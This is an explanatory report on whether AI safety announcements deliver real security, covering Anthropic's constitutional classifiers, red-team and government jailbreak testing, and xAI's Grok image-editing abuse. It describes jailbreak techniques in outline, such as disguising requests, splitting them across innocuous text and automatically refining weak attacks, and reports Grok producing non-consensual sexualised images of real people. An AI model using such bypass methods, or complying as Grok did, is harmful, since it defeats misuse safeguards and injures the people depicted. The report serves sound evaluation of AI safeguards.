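# Do AI companies' safety announcements reflect real security gains, or mostly access control and filtering?

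## What AI companies announce and what would count as a security gain

AI companies sell access to large language models, programs that answer questions, write software and increasingly carry out long tasks with little supervision. Since 2025, several have announced models that, by the companies' own assessment, might help someone make a biological weapon or break into well-defended computers. They released the models anyway, saying that safeguards made the release acceptable. A safeguard is any measure, inside the model or around it, meant to stop people from using the model for harm.

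When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it described the model as "made safe for general use". On the same day, it offered the same underlying model, with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers under the name Claude Mythos 5. Similarly, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported in September that the company's Astra model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them unaided, and that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. Buyers, officials and reporters who read such announcements need to find out what the company has changed to make the model safe, if it is dangerous.

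### The layers around a hosted model

Fable 5 and Astra are hosted models, which means they run on computers the company controls and users send them requests over the internet. The company can therefore check requests before they reach the model and responses before they reach the user. Suppose someone asks such a model to find a flaw in the software that runs a water utility and to write a program that exploits it. The request is dual use, meaning it serves legitimate and harmful ends equally well. The utility's security staff might send it so they can repair the flaw, and an extortionist might send the same words.

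Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, describe the layers of safeguards they expected large developers to use. The first is a check on who holds the account, made before any request arrives. Identity checks make it harder for a banned user to return under another name. They also make access tiers possible, which give some users, usually verified ones, capabilities withheld from others. In its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, OpenAI grades users by trust, mission need and defensive impact. An account check does not change the model itself, although a company may serve differently trained versions to different tiers.

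The input classifier comes next. It is a separate and usually smaller AI system that reads the request and blocks it if it looks harmful. The company may then refuse the request or, as Anthropic does with Fable 5, pass it to a less capable model. Some classifiers, known as probes, read the main model's internal signals while it works. Like other classifiers, probes are separate from the main model and don't change it.

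If the classifier lets the water-utility request through, refusal training is the next obstacle. The developer has trained the model on examples of declined requests, or rewarded it for declining, until it declines such requests by itself. This training changes the model, but according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, current safety training modifies surface behaviour and leaves the underlying capabilities in place. Anyone who can retrain the model can undo it, sometimes with a few dozen harmful examples. Ordinary users of a hosted model can't retrain it, so those who try to get past the safeguards rephrase the request, split it into steps or set it in another context. A way of prompting that succeeds is called a jailbreak.

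An output classifier then reads the answer, often together with the request, and can block the answer before the user sees it. Like the input classifier, it runs outside the model.

The remaining layers work on a longer timescale. Staff and automated systems review stored logs for patterns that can't be seen in a single exchange, such as a harmful project split into harmless-looking pieces. Anthropic requires all traffic on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar capability to be retained for 30 days, partly for this purpose. When the review finds repeated abuse, the company suspends or bans the account and in grave cases reports the user to the authorities. Reviewing logs and acting against users don't change the model unless the company also uses the jailbreaks it finds in further training, as Clymer and colleagues propose.

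Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this arrangement "defense in depth" and says that the mechanisms together make misuse very difficult, even though each has holes. That reasoning is sound to the extent that the layers fail independently. A disguised request that gets past the input classifier may well get past the model too, and two layers then give little more protection than one.

Of the six layers, only refusal training changes the model. Developers could in principle also keep dangerous knowledge out of it by filtering the training data or making the model "unlearn" a subject afterwards. The Frontier Model Forum gives two reasons why they mostly do not. The data that would help an attacker alter a pathogen also help a researcher develop a vaccine, so thorough filtering would ruin the model for medicine. Modest retraining can also often restore what a model has unlearned.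 Developers rely more on measures they apply after deployment.

### Defining a security gain

A safeguard improves security if a specific attacker seeking a specific harm succeeds less often, needs more resources to succeed, or is detected earlier. A claim that a system is "safer" has no fixed meaning unless it specifies the attacker and the harm.

The strength of a safety claim depends on which attacker it considers. Clymer and colleagues build their argument around a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) found that most company thresholds also concern help to low-skilled attackers, and that the policies generally leave out skilled and well-funded groups, although these may be able to do the greatest harm. A company can therefore meet its own standard in good faith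 without showing that it has reduced the risk from a state hacking unit.

Uplift is what a model adds to an attacker's abilities beyond what other available tools already provide. The British government's testing body, the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute, or UK AISI), planned its uplift studies on this basis, comparing the use of AI with existing tools such as internet search. By this measure, a filter that blocks only information anyone can find in a library prevents no uplift. How much uplift is too much remains a matter of judgement. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that company policies use the terms "significant" or "material" uplift without an agreed definition.

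The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* already recommends that a developer first state what its safeguards must prevent, ideally specifying the threat actors and assumptions, then list the safeguards and gather evidence that they suffice.

### Access control and the sceptic's complaint

Access control can be a form of security, as passwords, file permissions and locked server rooms are, so critics who sometimes ask whether a company has delivered security or merely access control are posing a partly false choice. UK AISI counts as safeguards both measures that keep attackers from reaching a system and measures that stop attackers who have got in. If an identity check keeps extortionists away from a model that writes working exploits, it is a security gain by the definition above.

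The remaining, more specific complaint is that the capability is still there and the barrier in front of it may be thin. The first half is correct, and the companies do not dispute it. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* says that Fable 5 without its safeguards has the same hacking abilities as Mythos. That alone does not settle whether the safeguards improve security, since a bank vault also protects money without removing it. But it makes a failure more serious, because a single breach of the barrier exposes everything behind it, and a thief who copied the model's parameters would have the capability without the classifiers, logs or account checks.

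The second half is an empirical claim, and general evidence gives it some support. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* accepts that Anthropic had reason for a cautious rollout but objects that people can jailbreak the guardrails on any publicly released model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes progress in layering safeguards but says attackers still succeed at a high rate. These findings cover many models and defences of varying strength, so finding out how strong a particular safeguard is, and against whom, requires testing it directly.

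### The lower of two costs

Even a thick barrier may achieve little if there is an easy way round it. A simple model, offered only as an illustration, makes the point. An attacker who wants a certain capability can get past this company's safeguards, at a cost in time, accounts and skill, or can get the same capability elsewhere: from a rival's model, from a model that anyone can download, or from a hired specialist. A sensible attacker takes the cheaper route, so

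cost to the attacker = the lower of (cost of getting past the safeguards, cost of getting it elsewhere).

Suppose the capability is worth $20,000 to an extortionist. All the figures here are invented.

| Situation | Getting past the safeguards | Getting it elsewhere | Attacker's cost | Worth attempting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak safeguards | $4,000 | $25,000 | $4,000 | Yes |
| Strong safeguards | $60,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 | No |
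| Safeguards twice as strong | $120,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 | No |
| Strong safeguards, similar model free to download | $60,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 | Yes |

Moving from weak to strong safeguards adds $56,000 to the cost of the direct route, but only $21,000 to what the attacker must pay. That is enough to make the attack unprofitable, so the security gain is real. Doubling the strength again adds no protection against this attacker. In the last row, the company's safeguards are as strong as before, but they no longer prevent the attack because of something another developer did.

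Safeguards therefore matter most on the most advanced model, which is hardest to replace, and they lose value as other models catch up. The Berkman Klein Center's *The Anthropic ‘Fable’ saga proves* (2026) quotes the security writer Bruce Schneier, who assumes that rival frontier models are no more than a few months behind Anthropic's best and open-source models less than a year behind. On those figures, a safeguard gives defenders time to repair their systems, and it is worth much less if they don't use that time.

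Anthropic uses similar reasoning when it helps its case. After outside researchers got past some of Fable 5's safeguards, the company argued that the finding was minor because weaker models already on the market could do the same things. The argument is legitimate, but a company that makes it must also accept that a safeguard is a minor gain if it blocks only what weaker models can already do.

Clymer and colleagues offer a fuller version, which replaces the single attacker with a population and counts cost in time. In simplified form,

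added harm per year = attempts per year × damage per success × (chance of success with the AI − chance of success without it).

Each chance of success is an average across attackers who differ in how long they will keep trying. The model treats safeguards as a delay. If a project needs 50 answers from the AI, and extracting them takes 200 extra hours of jailbreaking, the attacker reaches a given chance of success 200 hours later, and some attackers will have given up by then. The paper calls this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, several of them expert guesses. It is mainly useful for identifying the numbers a company would need before it could call a risk low, including the chance of success without the AI.

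### Four claims and their evidence

Announcements tend to blur four claims: that the model cannot do the harmful thing, that it will not, that the system blocks it, and that the company will notice. Researchers who write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use, make similar distinctions. *Safety Cases* (2024) explains them through a robber who does not steal a diamond. The robber may be an infant and unable to steal it, in jail and prevented from stealing it, or honest and unwilling to. The potential robber in this analogy is the AI system, but in misuse it is the user, so noticing the user should be a separate claim.

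To support a claim that a model "cannot" do something, skilled people need to test it with its refusals removed and try to make it succeed. Of the four claims, this one has the best-established methods. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) expected early safety cases to rest on arguments of this kind, and expected those arguments to stop working once models crossed dangerous thresholds. That has happened for the models discussed here. Anthropic still used similar wording in June 2026, when it wrote that Fable 5 "provides no such unique offensive capabilities" and gave its safeguards as the reason. This describes what the system blocks as if it were something the model cannot do.

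To support a claim that a model "will not" do something, a company needs refusal rates under attack. A model that declines every plainly worded request may comply once someone rewords it, so a score on plain requests shows little about how well its refusals hold up under attack. If outsiders can retrain the model, the refusals also have to survive retraining.

A company's claim that its system blocks harmful requests should be tested by a red team, people who attack the system with permission. In Clymer and colleagues' design, the attackers have at least as many resources as the real adversary and earn large sums for success. They work against safeguards like those in the released product, and graders compare each answer they extract with what the unrestricted model would have given. The result is a curve of harmful requests fulfilled against hours spent, which is far more informative than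 a single percentage of requests blocked.

Published evidence has often fallen short of this. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which assesses AI companies from outside, noted that Anthropic's standard for safeguarding dangerous models listed red-teaming, monitoring and rapid repair as goals but included no measurable protocols. For biology, however, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* found decent evidence from OpenAI and especially Anthropic that their safeguards were fairly robust, though no complete safety case. It found that Google DeepMind had published almost nothing about its safeguards.

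Companies' announcements seldom give numbers to support the claim that the company will notice misuse. Useful evidence would include the share of abusive accounts that reviewers find, how long they take to find them, and how much effort a banned user needs to regain access. Clymer and colleagues would have a separate team measure that effort and add it to the red team's hours. They also ask whether the company can react in time. In one simulation with example inputs, risk took three months to reach an unacceptable level after the appearance of a universal jailbreak, a single reusable method of bypassing the model's safeguards across requests. A developer who responded within one month therefore stayed below that level. The result assumes that the harm develops slowly, as when a novice needs months to complete a weapons project. If a few answers are enough to do the damage, reviewers may identify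 the culprit from logs only afterwards. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast-moving threats as an open problem.

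## Anthropic's classifiers, 2025 to early 2026: a filter that was measured

Anthropic built a set of filters, called constitutional classifiers, to block harmful requests involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. To support its claim that the filters work, the company paid people to try to break them and published how far they got. It tested several versions between early 2025 and January 2026. These differed a good deal in strictness and cost, so a good result for one version proves little about the next.

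### From written rules to a filter

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains how Anthropic makes its classifiers. The developers start with a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The chemical-weapons version permits explanations of school chemistry and household chemicals. It forbids help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals, or with producing them on a larger scale. The list includes permitted content so that the filter doesn't block everything that sounds like chemistry.

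The developers then need a very large number of examples. A language model without refusal training writes requests covering the constitution's categories, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Other programs translate and paraphrase this material or insert it into known jailbreaks. Another model writes new attacks based on descriptions of jailbreaking techniques. The developers also add harmless text from contractors.

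Training on these labelled examples turns two language models into classifiers. The input classifier also trains on requests that try to set up a code that would make the answer look innocent. As the main model writes, the output classifier estimates after each token (a word or part of a word) whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the system cuts the answer off. A lower threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more legitimate work. In one version, the developers looked for the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while adding no more than 0.5 percentage points of refusals on a public collection of longer conversations. They allowed up to 5% on two other tests.

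A keyword filter, by contrast, compares text with a list of forbidden strings. It blocks a history student who names a nerve agent, but lets through a request that misspells the name or describes the substance instead. A classifier trained on the same request in many languages and phrasings can often get both cases right. UNU's *From ‘Catching Bad Words’ to ‘Understanding Bad Intent’* draws this contrast in its title, but "understanding bad intent" overstates what a classifier does. The classifier receives only text, and the text of a dual-use request doesn't reveal the sender's purpose. Developers also can't tell from reading the constitution which disguised requests will get through, so they have to find out by attacking the classifier.

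### Two systems behind the first results

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for finding security flaws. About 183 actively participated, trying to extract answers to ten CBRN questions for a reward of up to $15,000. A language model graded each answer against details that an unrestricted model typically gives. An answer passed if it scored at least half as well as the unrestricted model's.

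None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions. When the graders required as much detail as the unrestricted model gave, no participant succeeded on more than six questions, even across all their reports combined. The researchers estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours in total, with a range from 3,242 to 7,417, and quote the lower end as "over 3,000". The estimate relies partly on self-reported hours and may be too high.

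The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. It therefore showed that a very strict filter can hold off skilled attackers for a long time, but not that a filter practical for paying customers could do so.

The researchers built a second version for everyday use, with smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted content. They tested it against machine-generated jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons, including 5,681 that used techniques absent from its training. Without classifiers, 86% of the attempts succeeded. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the rate fell to 4.4% with them. The refusal rate on a sample of 5,000 real conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the computation needed to run the model rose by 23.7%.

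These attacks were fixed in advance, so nobody revised them after seeing what the classifier blocked. The starting figure of 86% also depends on the choice of attacks, because the researchers first discarded those that failed even against a model with no refusal training. On a sample of prompts from the human red-teaming, refusal training alone let through about 14%, and the strict prototype cut that to 0.5%. The classifiers reduced successful attacks by a factor of just under 20 in the first test and 28 in the second, and this relative reduction is a more reliable finding than either starting rate.

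The most successful participants mostly exploited the grading rather than getting past the filter. They reworded questions until they were nearly harmless, or drew out very long answers that scored points through their length. One apparent universal jailbreak came from a programming error that let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had triggered. A red team that tests only the classifier would miss that kind of error.

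The programmer Simon Willison objected to the goal itself: a jailbreak that worked on only some of the ten questions would already reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because they have in mind a novice who must get through many steps, can't check the answers and so needs reliable help with nearly all of them. Their illustrative model takes the best participant's record, six good answers out of ten, as the chance of detailed help at each step. If a partial answer counts as a failure, which simplifies their model, then

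chance of detailed help with all N steps = 0.6^N,

or about 0.6% for ten steps. The arithmetic assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker has no other source for the missing ones. Willison's point still holds for any project in which one or two answers do most of the damage.

In February 2025 Anthropic opened another version to the public, with eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), four of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question completed all eight. The fastest needed an estimated 33 hours and the average was 50. Anthropic's later summary counts one universal jailbreak, presumably because the other three combined several methods. Unlike a real attacker, all four had a grader to tell them whether each answer was good enough, and they needed at least 40 rounds of this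 feedback on the sixth question.

### The May 2025 case for releasing Claude Opus 4

Claude Opus 4 was the first model Anthropic released under the protections its policy calls AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The safeguards report explains why the company thought those protections were sufficient. Anthropic's policy required robustness to "persistent attempts to misuse" the model. The company judged that nobody could reliably quantify this robustness, and interpreted the requirement as a duty to identify the most likely routes from an AI model to a CBRN weapon and place significant obstacles on them.

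The report concentrates on people with basic scientific training who need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It provisionally sets aside projects that need only a short exchange, and it claims less protection against routes to a weapon that the classifiers don't target. Anthropic considers both cases less likely but admits that it is unsure.

Within that scope, the company worries most about an attacker who finds a good universal jailbreak through an ordinary internet search. This is a sensible priority because only the person who discovers the jailbreak has to spend the 33 hours or more, and others can copy it with almost no effort until the company blocks it.

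Anthropic argues that such jailbreaks will rarely be available. The public challenge showed that they are hard to find, and few people have a reason to look, because the classifiers block little that ordinary customers want and vetted users can apply for an exemption. If someone finds one, Anthropic expects to learn of it through rewards of up to $26,000, hired firms that watch forums and black markets, and slower classifiers that search past traffic. The company can then retrain the filter.

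The company has evidence for that last step. It took about 16,000 prompts from the earlier red-teaming, had a language model write variations on the jailbreaks in the first half, and trained a new classifier on them. The success rate of the attacks in the second half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took an hour or two, though putting it into service may take days. But the false positive rate on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. The average over all traffic obscures this increase because most customers never ask about advanced biology, and those who do get nearly all of the extra false positives.

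From these premises, Anthropic concludes that a highly effective public jailbreak will exist on at most one day in every five to ten. At that rate, an attacker would have 9 to 18 days of access during a three-month project, enough for dozens of questions. Anthropic's case therefore also depends on jailbreaks making the model's answers worse.

Anthropic tested this in a small trial. It asked 24 people with scientific training but no experience in biology to write a plan for acquiring an infectious virus. Eight had only internet search, eight had an unrestricted model, and eight had a protected model with a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. The group with the unrestricted model did significantly better than the other two. The jailbreak group did about as well as the internet search group, so the jailbroken model provided little or no uplift.

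Each group had eight people, so a moderate benefit could easily go unnoticed. The trial also tested only one jailbreak, and Anthropic warns against applying the result to others. Scores from the public challenge are even weaker evidence. The unrestricted model outscored the successful jailbreaks on seven of the eight questions, but Anthropic attributes much of the gap to participants moving on as soon as they passed.

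The report gives reasons to think the remaining routes are unlikely, but almost no measurements. These routes include a jailbreak that someone keeps secret or sells, an abused exemption and a stolen copy of the model.

The public version leaves out the details of the threat models and how the protections work when a partner company hosts the model. Anthropic says the full version contains proprietary information, unfinished analyses and material that could help attackers. Keeping material from attackers is a good reason for secrecy, but omitting the threat details matters because the whole argument depends on Anthropic having picked the right threats. Outsiders can't tell whether the classifiers cover the weapons an attacker would be most likely to attempt. The public results show only that the classifiers blocked all the material from an internal biology trial and between 65% and 72% of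 two public test sets, which deliberately exclude the most dangerous questions.

### What the government testers found

Two government bodies, UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), saw much more. They tested successive versions of the classifiers before and after release. Each announced the work itself, UK AISI in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* and CAISI in *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation*, published by its parent agency, NIST. Anthropic, the company being tested, published the fuller list of findings in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

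Anthropic gave the testers prototype safeguards, along with models at every level of protection from none to full. It also shared descriptions of the architecture, lists of known weaknesses and the detailed content rules. The testers could see the classifiers' scores, so they knew how close each attempt had come to succeeding. They were in touch with the company daily at critical stages.

The testers found several universal jailbreaks. Some disguised the request or the answer, and one exposed a weakness so basic that Anthropic redesigned the safeguards instead of patching it. They also built software that repeatedly refined a weak jailbreak until it was effective. No ordinary attacker has this much inside knowledge, so the findings prove that the weaknesses existed but don't establish how long an outsider would need to find them. They do show why a company shouldn't rely on prize money alone.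 A few specialists with good access found several universal jailbreaks, while hundreds of outsiders in the public challenge had found one.

### The January 2026 version

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) traces many of the remaining failures to the first system's practice of judging the request and the answer separately. An attacker could scatter a harmful request through innocent-looking text, or have the model answer in terms that made sense only alongside the request. The new "exchange classifier" evaluates the answer together with the request, which made these tricks harder but required 50% more computation than the pair of classifiers it replaced.

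To reduce the compute needed, the researchers added a lightweight first classifier that checks all traffic and passes on only what looks suspicious. The system can tolerate many false alarms at this stage because each one leads to a second check, not a refusal. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, which needs almost no extra compute because it uses signals the main model already produces. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a stronger classifier, and the system then combines both scores.

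A second layer of defence adds more protection when it uses a different kind of evidence from the first, because the two are less likely to miss the same attacks. Cunningham and colleagues compared the scores that different classifiers gave to the same jailbreak attempts. The probe agreed less with an external classifier than two external classifiers agreed with each other, and combining the probe with an external classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two external ones.

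For each version, the researchers counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that got the model to answer at least six of eight CBRN questions with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model.

| Version | Attack attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Added computation (first version = 100) | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 100 | 0.073% |
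| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Exchange classifiers in two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier (final) | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The added computation has clearly fallen. Anthropic puts it at about 1% on one of its large models, compared with 23.7% for the early 2025 version. In a month of running alongside real traffic, the final system would have refused one request in 2,000 (0.05%), which Anthropic calls an 87% drop from the early 2025 version's 0.38%. The drop is about a third when measured against the retuned older system in the table, and the two intermediate versions refused fewer requests than the final one.

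The gain in strength is less certain than the third-to-last column suggests. Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours. At the oldest system's rate, the same number of attempts would have produced about four. If the attempts were independent, there would be a roughly 12% chance of finding one or none at that rate. The design gives good reason to expect an improvement, but a single vulnerability is too little evidence to establish its size.

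The claim of "no universal jailbreak" also depends on how the researchers define the term. Here they required an attack to answer all eight questions in at least half the detail. Elsewhere in the same paper they define a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of questions, and by that definition the single vulnerability arguably qualifies. According to a footnote, experts outside the reward programme did find universal jailbreaks in the two-stage version without the probe, with substantial effort and automated tools. Participants in the reward programme had found none that answered all eight questions.

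Some of these attacks also make the model less useful. On a test of graduate-level science, Claude Opus 4 scored 74% normally, 49% under one jailbreak and 32% under another. Because the loss varies this much, Cunningham and colleagues conclude that attackers can probably find methods that cause less of it.

### From minutes to hours

The UK AI Security Institute, which is outside Anthropic, has published figures that cover more than one developer. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compared two leading models, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the earlier model's safeguards and more than 7 hours to break the later model's. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations.

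The institute doesn't name the two models, so the change may not reflect one company's progress. The figures also measure different kinds of work, because the expert used a public attack on the earlier model but had to invent a new one for the later model. This is a real gain, since it stops attackers who can only copy existing attacks. The institute expects a novice would need far longer than 7 hours.

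It nevertheless found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, and the answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of an unprotected model. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute published a stronger automated attack, which it believes is the first such attack to succeed against constitutional classifiers. Davies (2025), a member of the institute's red team, had already warned in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that attackers' methods improve along with the defences, and that developers facing determined adversaries are "a long way from cracking it".

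The classifiers have increased the time it takes to get past the safeguards from minutes with a known trick to hours or days of skilled work. Attackers also risk the company noticing and fixing the weakness. The institute calls the time that defenders can gain in this way an "adaptation buffer".

The added difficulty of breaking the safeguards applies to a narrow set of harms. Davies reports that the team needed about 5 hours to break one model's safeguards on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other harmful subjects. Protection also varies widely between companies, and is linked more to investment than to a model's intelligence. In data from a public attack competition, models' scores on a science test explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well they resisted attacks.

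Extending the filters to other subjects takes extra training and also risks refusing more legitimate requests. The institute suggests that misuse is easier to block where the knowledge has few harmless uses. Very few of Anthropic's customers have an honest reason to ask how to make a nerve agent, but many have one to ask how to find a flaw in software. A refusal rate of 0.05% for CBRN classifiers is therefore a poor guide to how many legitimate requests are refused by the broader classifiers that Anthropic later put on Fable 5.

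## Grok's image editing, January 2026: a paywall offered as a fix

In January 2026, xAI responded to a wave of abuse by restricting who could request images, whereas Anthropic's classifiers screen what users request. Users of xAI's chatbot, Grok, had been turning photographs of real people, mostly women but also some children, into sexualised pictures without their consent. On 8 January, Grok's account on the social network X began replying to image requests with a message that image generation and editing were "currently limited to paying subscribers".

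The most detailed account of the episode is the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), which draws on submissions from xAI and its sister company X Corp., the operator of X. People can reach Grok by tagging the @Grok account in a public thread, opening the Grok tab inside X, or using the separate Grok app and website. When tagged, @Grok posts the picture in the thread for everyone there to see. In the tab and the separate app, the picture stays private until the user shares it. xAI restricted these routes at different times, and some of the later confusion comes from announcements that covered only one of them.

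### How the images spread

The @Grok account became able to edit photographs in spring 2025. In July, xAI switched to an image model better at keeping a person's face recognisable, and just before Christmas X added an "Edit Image" button to pictures, including those other people had posted.

The New York Times (2026) found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, and conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of them contained sexualised imagery of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, also counted men and children and estimated just over three million sexualised images, including about 23,000 of children. Neither estimate shows how many images were made without consent, because nobody can tell from a picture whether the person in it agreed. The commissioner took no position on the total but noted that the companies did not deny that the images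 included non-consensual ones and child abuse material.

xAI did have safeguards at the time. It told the commissioner that it filtered requests and outputs, partly with classifiers that checked for keywords such as "child", and that it compared images with databases of known abuse material. A database of known images can't contain a picture that Grok has only just made. The companies said that "adversarial users" got past the safeguards with innocuous-sounding words.

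In a privacy assessment written before the episode, xAI foresaw that Grok could be used for sexual exploitation. Besides filters, the company relied on capping requests from people who weren't logged in, to make abusers more likely to use accounts it could identify and close. It rated the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes a "low" risk and did not consider that many users might make them. xAI followed the same reasoning when it limited image generation to subscribers, by which time the abuse already ran to millions of pictures.

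### Who could ask, where, and for what

The table gives the measures in the order in which the companies say they introduced them.

| Date (2026) | Measure | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 January | Only X Premium subscribers can generate images through @Grok | Who could ask, on one route |
| 8 January | @Grok blocks sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people | What the system would produce, on one route |
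| 14 January | The same block extends to the Grok tab and the separate app and website | What the system would produce, on every route |
| 14 January | X blocks images of real people in revealing clothing in places where they are illegal | Where people could ask |
| By June | Non-subscribers lose the main image tool in the separate app and get fewer images in its chat | Who could ask, and how often |
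| By June | Filters get better at spotting requests to remove or alter clothing, and images of minors | What the system would produce |

The blocks on content need not have changed the image model. The commissioner's report mentions refined classifiers and better detection, but no retraining.

The companies' public statements don't quite match what they told the commissioner. A 14 January post on X presented the block on editing real people into revealing clothing as new. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) reported the post the next day. The block applied to all users, including subscribers, but Gizmodo noted that it covered only requests made by tagging @Grok, and that the Grok tab on X had different rules. The companies told the commissioner that the @Grok block had already been in place for six days by then, and that xAI extended it to everything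 else on 14 January. Journalists' tests fit the narrower public version better.

### What the paywall could achieve

Grok was still producing "undressing" images on X on 9 January, the morning after the subscription limit began, according to Burgess's *X didn't fix Grok's 'undressing' problem* in Wired. NewsNation's *Grok still pumps out deepfakes despite new X restriction* described a way to edit pictures within X without a subscription, and Arab News' *Musk's AI bot Grok limits image generation on X to paid users* (2026) noted that the separate app still made images for free. Ashley St Clair, one of the women whose photographs users had altered, told Nolan (2026) that the limit was not effective at all because many of the accounts targeting her were already verified, a status that X sells with its subscriptions.

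People who only wanted the picture could therefore get it without paying, by using a free service from the same company. Non-subscribers had to pay only if they wanted Grok to post the picture under the victim's post, where the victim and all the victim's followers would see it. Such posts do real harm, so making them less common is a security gain even if the same people can still make the pictures in private.

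The better argument for the paywall is that it makes users easier to identify. TechSpot pointed out that X has subscribers' full details and card information, so they presumably won't create images that could be traced to them. Payment details can deter people who fear exposure and help the police find anyone who isn't deterred. X Corp. told the commissioner that it suspended accounts for repeated or egregious violations and reported some to law enforcement, though the commissioner's report gives no count of either. But a card payment establishes only that somebody can pay, which is a much weaker test than the checks of identity and purpose in programmes such as OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber. An abuser who pays can use the same system as before, and only a restriction on the images themselves can stop that person from creating abusive ones.

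There is some evidence of improvement. A news report carried by LexisNexis (2026) described a noticeable decline in explicit deepfakes after the limit took effect. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* reports that AI Forensics, a non-profit research group, analysed images Grok generated between 25 December and 1 January and found that 53% showed people in "minimal attire". The Privacy Commissioner reported that this share had fallen to nearly 10% by 13 and 14 January.

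That is a large fall, and most of it happened before the restrictions of 14 January. But it is weak evidence that the paywall worked, because xAI says it began blocking sexualised deepfakes through @Grok on the day the paywall began. A paywall reduces the number of pictures, but it lowers the sexualised share only if people who make such pictures are less willing to pay than other users. A block lowers that share directly, so it is the more likely explanation. Publicity and the threat of prosecution may also have deterred some users.

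To show that the paywall worked, X would have had to publish figures that only it and xAI hold. The most important is the share of abusive requests that came from accounts which were already paying before 8 January. Call it p, and let m be the share of the remaining requests whose senders then subscribed or moved to a free route. If paying abusers carry on as before,

share of abuse that continues = p + (1 − p) × m.

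If p were 40% and m were 50% (both invented figures), 70% of the abuse would continue. If payment details do deter people, abusive requests from paying accounts should also fall, which xAI could check in its logs. The count would have to cover the Grok tab and the separate app as well as @Grok, because abuse that had moved between them could otherwise seem to have stopped. xAI could have separated the effects of the two measures of 8 January by starting them a few days apart, or by sending the same test requests from paying accounts with the content block off and then on. To test the claim about tracing, it could have reported how many abusers it identified through payment details and how quickly it closed their accounts.

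X Corp. told the commissioner in March that its measures together had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. The commissioner replied that it was unclear what total the companies had halved. xAI supplied no figures on effectiveness for the separate app and said it had no reliable way to count the harmful images made there.

### Tests after 14 January

Unlike the paywall, the block on editing real people was supposed to stop subscribers too. The best-documented test of the block appears in the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. Nine Reuters reporters in the US and the UK gave Grok photographs of themselves and each other fully clothed, and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions. They made up stories in which the person in the photograph had not consented.

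Between 14 and 16 January, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%). In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had told it that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 that the pictures would be used to degrade the person. On 27 and 28 January, it complied with 29 of 43 requests (67%). With so few requests, a drop that large would appear by chance about one time in ten. The first batch also began on the day of the announcement, so the reporters may have sent some requests before the new restrictions took effect.

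The reporters said openly that the person objected, and Grok usually went ahead, so these were not jailbreaks of the kind the companies had blamed, in which users disguise what they want. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama declined identical or nearly identical requests every time, so refusing them was clearly feasible. Grok's 24 failures to comply are hard to attribute to a safeguard, because only seven came with a message calling the request inappropriate. In other cases Grok did not answer, returned a generic error or drew somebody else. The reporters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, so the test does not show how Grok would have handled those.

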